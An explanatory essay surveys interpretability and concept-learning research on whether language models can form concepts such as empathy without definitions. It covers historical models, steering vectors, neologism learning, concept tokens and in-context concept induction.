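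The researchers also asked TypewriterLM the meaning of nine words whose uses had changed during the Industrial Revolution. It explained "train" as a set of cars drawn by a locomotive, but described a "coach" as a vehicle drawn by horses. Its answers generally reflected how the words were used in the period its training text came from. Some were poor definitions. The model wrote that a wheel is "revolved by a locomotive", although it must have read about many wheels unrelated to railways. An equally odd definition of "sympathy" would not show that it lacked the concept.

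TimeCapsule's explanations of unknown words are even harder to interpret. Given the word "computer", it wrote about an enlarged lung "infiltrated with pus". Grigorian and Yaghoobian argue that the model connected computing with statistics, then with statistics of illness and death, and so with lungs, but they did not test for these steps inside the model. A simpler explanation is that a weak model was given an unhelpful prompt and produced medical text, which makes up 7 per cent of its training documents. Given the word "empathy", such a model could also write a fluent passage unrelated to the concept.

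Grigorian and Yaghoobian also compared word vectors, which is closer to the search for concept directions. They drew an axis from "nature" to "factory" and measured how far the vector for "time" extended along it. The value was 14.15 in TimeCapsule and 6.67 in a modern BERT model. They interpret the higher value in TimeCapsule as a closer association between time and factories in the nineteenth century. But unlike cosine similarity, this measurement grows with the length of the vector for "time", which can differ between separately trained models. In a separate analysis of 50 words, "progress" was near "empire" and "dominion" in TimeCapsule, but near "improvement" and "machine" in BERT. The same approach could show whether a historical model places "sympathy" closer to "pity" or to "understanding".

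To study moral judgements, Yakura and colleagues had 240 people talk to either Talkie or GPT-5.5, then predict whether that model would call various situations good, bad or neither. People usually think that past societies were more moral than the present one, and those who used Talkie became less inclined to think so than those who used GPT-5.5. The study tested people's beliefs, so it indicates that Talkie's answers affected its readers but doesn't show how the model represents kindness or concern.

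Yakura and colleagues also point out that no available modern model differs from a historical one only in its cut-off date. Talkie and GPT-5.5 also differ in size, training methods and text quality, among other things. Any difference between their empathy directions could therefore have many causes other than their exposure to the word "empathy".

### Testing a model from 1913 for empathy

None of these experiments tested whether a historical model has an internal representation of empathy or sympathy. Such a test would take much less work than training a new model without definitions, because anyone can download TypewriterLM and Talkie and record their activations.

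Researchers could write pairs of replies to the same news in the style of the period, with one reply showing that its writer understands the other person's feelings and the other ignoring them. They could then test the resulting direction on new kinds of situation, compare it with averages of static word vectors from the same historical text, and use it to steer the basic model as it continues a letter.

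Researchers would also need to check whether the word appeared in the model's training data. They could compare the probabilities the model assigns to "empathy" and "sympathy" in sentences where a modern reader would accept either. Familiar pieces of the word could affect the result, as with the natural-looking invented nouns in the grammar experiments.

A success would be good evidence that a model can represent what we call empathy with little or no exposure to the word, but much weaker evidence that it can do so without definitions. In 1759, Adam Smith wrote in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* that "sympathy" could denote "our fellow-feeling with any passion whatever", which is close to some modern definitions of empathy. A large collection of books from 1700 to 1913 probably contains that sentence many times, so researchers would have to remove it and others like it before training.

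## How models form concepts from examples when no definition is given

Researchers can give a trained model a new label with no definition, along with examples of what it stands for. They then test whether the model can use the concept and define it. This takes far less computing than training a new model without definitions, but the trained model has already read many definitions of other words.

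### A city that the training text never names

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could use traces in other documents to work out a fact deleted from its training text. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements, such as that "City 50337" is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. None of the statements identified City 50337 as Paris. One distance places the city on a circle around Sydney, a second distance, from another city, narrows it to the two points where the circles cross, and a third usually settles which point is right. The test questions included none of these distances, so to answer correctly the model had to have combined them during training.

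The researchers used five hidden cities with about 5,000 statements each and compared them only with places at least 2,000 kilometres away. Four other tasks had the same structure.

| Training examples | Hidden item | Result with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Distances and directions to known cities | The city | Named it 56% of the time |
| Inputs and outputs of a named function | The rule, such as x + 14 | Wrote most simple rules correctly, but struggled with more complex ones |
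| Results of single coin flips | The coin's bias | Low accuracy, though the probabilities separated biases of 0.7 and 0.8 in 22 of 24 models |
| Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s are odd or even | Each hidden value | Gave the correct value 80% probability on average |
| Outputs of two functions without names | Which two functions | Poor, but better than the baseline |

The last task is the closest to learning about empathy from stories that never use the word. In the other tasks, a label such as "City 50337" marks which facts belong together. Without a label, the model has to discover that there is something to learn about, and it was much less reliable at this.

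Putting up to 200 of the examples in the prompt worked worse than fine-tuning on them, and essentially failed for the cities, the coins and the hidden values. But the model had to answer without first reasoning in writing. GPT-4 also did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, so these 2024 failures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Model size also seems to matter in a later experiment, described in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026). Training GPT-4.1 only to name birds, using archaic names, gave it a broadly nineteenth-century persona. The effect was much weaker in an open model and not significant in the small Qwen3-8B.

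None of these models had to form a new concept. GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris is and what people eat there, and GPT-4.1's earlier training data included plenty of nineteenth-century prose. The training examples indicated which existing concept was relevant.

### What the fine-tuning adds

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for evidence of this inside a model. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on the city and function tasks, and on a task in which the model always chose the safer or always the riskier of two options. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, and recorded what the added weights contributed at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Almost all the contributions lay along a single line.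 The fine-tuning had in effect added a steering vector, and training such a vector directly worked at least as well as LoRA.

In the model trained to choose safely, the tokens that the vector raised most included "lowering", "cautious", "clarinet", and Chinese and Kannada words for reduction. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had a general representation of the concept and that training found a direction that activates it. This would also explain why a model trained only to make choices can report that it prefers safety. A vector that makes the model favour caution can affect both its choices and its words, so the model need not observe its own behaviour to report the preference.

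Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found the same pattern with other behaviours. After training on examples of insecure code, a Qwen model described its code as insecure in 85 per cent of test answers, and a single steering vector produced that description in 87 per cent. The vectors for insecure code and risky choices were almost at right angles, and each had little effect on answers to questions about the other behaviour. If the models had learned a general ability to describe themselves, the vectors should have transferred better.

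When Wang and colleagues repeated the training for the same function from different starting points, the resulting vectors had low cosine similarities with one another, which complicates the idea that training finds an existing direction. The vectors also differed from the obvious candidate for that direction, the activation for the function's real name minus the activation for its code name. Several different directions at one layer can therefore lead the later layers to the same concept. The same could be true of empathy, so low cosine similarity between two studies' empathy directions would not prove that the directions represent different things.

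### A new word learned from examples

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, reduced what the model can learn to the embedding of one word. Suppose the new word is "zib" and the behaviour is flattery. The method has four steps:

1. Freeze every weight in the model, add "zib" to the vocabulary and give it the embedding of an unrelated word.
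2. Collect questions, each with a flattering answer and the model's ordinary answer, and add "Give me a zib answer" to each question.
3. Adjust only the embedding of "zib" until the flattering answers become more probable and the ordinary ones less so.
4. Ask the model what "zib" means.

They did this for seven behaviours in Gemma 3 4B, using 700 questions with three sets of answers each, and tested the words on 100 new questions. They measured how much of the gap between ordinary answers and training answers each word closed:

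(score with the new word − ordinary score) / (training score − ordinary score)

For flattery, a language model rated the ordinary answers 1.6 out of 10 and the training answers 8.5. The new word raised the rating to about 8.7, an increase equal to 103 per cent of the gap between the two.

The researchers tested the model's explanations by putting them into the prompt in place of the new word, a check they call plug-in evaluation. They tried single-word synonyms and longer descriptions that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from Gemma's answers to twelve questions about the word.

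| Behaviour | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The new words worked well for every behaviour except long answers, so a model can learn to use a label from examples alone. There is weaker evidence that it can also explain the label. A description can produce the behaviour without being accurate. The description for wrong answers was to use random words and strings of characters. That would certainly make answers wrong, but it is a strange description of the training answers, which were simply incorrect. Gemma's replies to the questions may also have shown the behaviour, in which case Gemini could have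 described the behaviour in those replies. Hewitt and colleagues raise this possibility for "like", and it could apply equally to flattery.

Some of Gemma's own statements are better evidence. It said that wrong-answer responses show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt", although no training example had described them. But such explanations are unreliable. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) reports that a model asked about its new word sometimes invented more words. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a post about the research, Hewitt says that nobody has yet established when models can explain what they have learned, and suggests that concepts less closely tied to particular words may be harder for them to explain. Empathy is probably one of those concepts.

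The new word also has an input embedding but no output vector, so the model can read "zib" but can't write it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains both vectors, using questions about the trait as well as requests for it.

### Synonyms that work only for models

In an early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of a new word it had learned for one-sentence answers. One was "lack". Adding "Give me a lack answer" to questions cut Gemma's replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though the synonym had looked like a mistake. Asked this way for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers, then wrote "Repeat." The same request cut the median reply from 37 sentences to 4 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, a separate model that had never seen the new word.

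The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that affects models the same way as the new word but seems unrelated to it to human readers. A person might also guess that a "lack answer" should leave something out, so people and models may differ less than the name suggests. Not all odd requests have this effect. "Record", another suggested synonym for one-sentence answers, closed none of the gap.

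Other strange synonyms may have a simpler explanation, since Gemma seems to have described the embedding each word started with more than what training had added. The word for short answers started with the embedding of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The word for frequent use of "like" started with the embedding of "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Of the four tests of survival, this learned word passed intervention, because using it closed the whole gap, but failed explanation, because asking for a "solitary" answer hardly increased the use of "like".

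### A new word learned from definitions

Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, also trained a single embedding in a frozen model, but from definitions instead of examples. One of their concepts was recasting, in which a language teacher repeats a pupil's sentence correctly without pointing out the mistake. If a pupil says "she like reading", the teacher might reply "She likes reading. What kind of books?" GPT-5 wrote eight definitions of recasting, and the researchers replaced the word with a new token all 64 times it appeared. They then adjusted the token's embedding to make the definitions as probable as possible.

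In a test of the token, Llama 3.1 8B played an English teacher and replied to 306 answers from pupils, 215 of which contained mistakes.

| Instruction to the model | Recast a mistake | Corrected a mistake in any way | "Corrected" an answer without mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about correction | 23% | 47% | 8% |
| Use "recasting" | 17% | 95% | 70% |
| Use the new token | 62% | 88% | 54% |
| Use "recasting", with all the definitions in the prompt | 94% | 99.5% | 90% |

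The name "recasting" mostly led the model to point out mistakes openly, so the definitions taught it something that the name did not. But they did not teach it when to apply the technique. Without any instruction, the model was 39 percentage points more likely to correct an answer with a mistake than one without. The difference was 35 points with the token and only 9 with the definitions in the prompt. Similarly, a model that had learned empathy from definitions might express understanding to someone who only wanted a train time.

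For a concept the model could already name, the definitions added little. Telling Llama not to generate "hallucinations", the usual term for invented facts, cut invented answers to factual questions from 28.7 to 19.1 per cent, while a token trained on 20 paragraphs of definitions cut them to 21.9 per cent. Both methods also made the model decline more questions it would otherwise have answered correctly.

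Sastre and Rosá trained one such token on Wikipedia's article about the Eiffel Tower and another on a 35-page article about the "Austral Tower", an invented landmark in Montevideo. With the Eiffel Tower token, Llama could name the tower's builder, summarise its history and make jokes about it. With the Austral Tower token, it described a famous tower in Montevideo but generated names, dates and heights that contradicted the article. The Eiffel Tower token could activate information already in Llama's weights, whereas the other token had to store everything itself and kept only the general idea.

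Hewitt and colleagues train a word on the answers that should follow a request containing it, so the word comes to prompt answers of that kind. The definition method trains a token on the text around it, so the token comes to represent what people say about the concept. Any change in behaviour must then come from the model's existing links between descriptions and actions. The results fit this difference, but the two studies used different models and concepts, so they do not show which method teaches more. To compare the methods directly, researchers could train one word on definitions of empathy and another on pairs of empathic and unempathic replies, in the same frozen model, then test both words on new kinds of situation and ask the model what each means.

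### Concepts formed within a prompt

A model can also pick up a concept from its prompt, without further training. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, studied this with a reverse dictionary task, in which the model is given a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and must supply the word, "moon". LLaMA 3 70B gave the exact word 80 per cent of the time after one worked example and 89 per cent after 24.

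The researchers then gave the model a false example, pairing the description they were about to ask about with an arbitrary capital letter, a random string or an unrelated word. When this was the only example, the model repeated the false label. As they added correct examples for other concepts, the model more often gave the correct word instead.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the model infers each concept from its relations to others. The added examples may also have clarified the task by showing that the right-hand side should be an ordinary word that fits the description. Either way, the model must have learned the correct word in training, because the prompt never included it. The descriptions are close to definitions, so the experiment shows that a model can find the word for a definition, but not that it can form a concept without one.

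Existing knowledge can also override a correct definition. *KoAGE* (2026) tested models on how newly coined Korean words had been formed. When a word looked familiar, the models tended to keep their first analysis even after reading its definition.

Lists of examples without descriptions are a better test. If a prompt contains "robin, raven, rook, redstart", a model expects another bird, although the four words also share a first letter. Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, propose that the model averages the embeddings of the listed words and then stretches the average along directions that are usually useful for finding what words have in common:

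d = A × s

Here s is the average embedding, A is a matrix that stays the same for every list, and d is the shift that the list causes in the activation. Suppose the first entry of an embedding measures being a bird, the second measures starting with "r", and all four words have the embedding (2, 2). If A triples the first entry and halves the second, then d = (6, 1).

| Candidate | Embedding | Dot product with s | Dot product with d |
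|---|---|---|---|
| eagle | (2, 0) | 4 | 12 |
| radio | (0, 2) | 4 | 2 |

The plain average cannot choose between "eagle" and "radio", but the stretched one clearly favours "eagle".

To test the proposal, the researchers gave five small models lists of four words from about a hundred concepts, including birds, prime numbers and positive personal qualities. They measured the shift d as the activation at the fourth word minus the activation at the same word on its own, after removing the average effect of position. In most layers, a matrix fitted to some lists predicted the shifts for new lists with more than 80 per cent of the highest achievable cosine similarity. That maximum was at most about 0.6, because the order of the words also affects the shift. The matrix did much better than one that could only rotate the average, and about as well as a neural network that could treat every list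 differently. It also worked for concepts left out of the fitting.

Adding a concept's average shift to Gemma 2 2B's activations made other words in the concept more likely and unrelated words less likely, while random vectors and shifts for other concepts had little effect. The researchers acknowledge that their account cannot explain how a model would form a wholly new concept, because A can only strengthen features that the words' embeddings already contain. A list such as "consoled, listened, reassured" could bring out something like empathy only if training had already given those words a shared feature.

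Models may learn to represent a new structure from examples without being able to use it, and stating the structure explicitly can help. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed unrelated words at random on a grid that the models were not shown. They then gave the models a long sequence of words, produced by moving from one word to a neighbouring one, and the models' activations gradually came to reflect the grid. The researchers next gave examples of a rule, such as moving two squares down, and asked the models to apply it to another word. On a four-by-four grid, open models were right only about 40 per cent of the time. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some were right more than 75 per cent of the time. The reasoning models tested, which write out intermediate steps, had some success from the sequence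 alone but were still unreliable.

### What the models had already read

All these experiments except the grid used concepts that the models already had the means to describe. Gemma had already been trained on dictionaries, advice columns and novels about flatterers when it learned its new word for flattery. The experiments show that a model can learn a new label without a definition, but they do not show that it could have formed the underlying concept from a training corpus without definitions. Testing that requires training a model from the start on text with definitions filtered out.

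Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, trained small models from scratch on 5.8 million tokens of speech to children, about as much as a child hears in a year. For each of 7,790 less common words, they collected sentences that used the word and put them in groups of five. They then replaced the word with a placeholder and trained the models to predict the text. The placeholder was the same for every word, so the models could not learn a permanent meaning for it and had to work out its current meaning from the other sentences in the group.

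The models were tested on words that had been kept out of their training. A model was given four sentences for each of four unknown words, then had to choose which word belonged in a further sentence. It chose correctly 72 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. LLaMA 3 8B, which was trained on vastly more text, scored 71 per cent on the same test.

These models had no encyclopedia to learn from, but they could connect one use of an unfamiliar word with others. However, the researchers did not filter out definitions, and adults sometimes explain words to children, so the models may have seen some. Matching sentences is also easier than understanding a word. If one unknown word is a verb and the other three are nouns, grammar alone may give the answer, and a shared word such as "snow" would be enough to connect two sentences. A harder test for empathy would hide the words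 "empathy" and "sympathy" and make the model choose between them using only ordinary examples of each.
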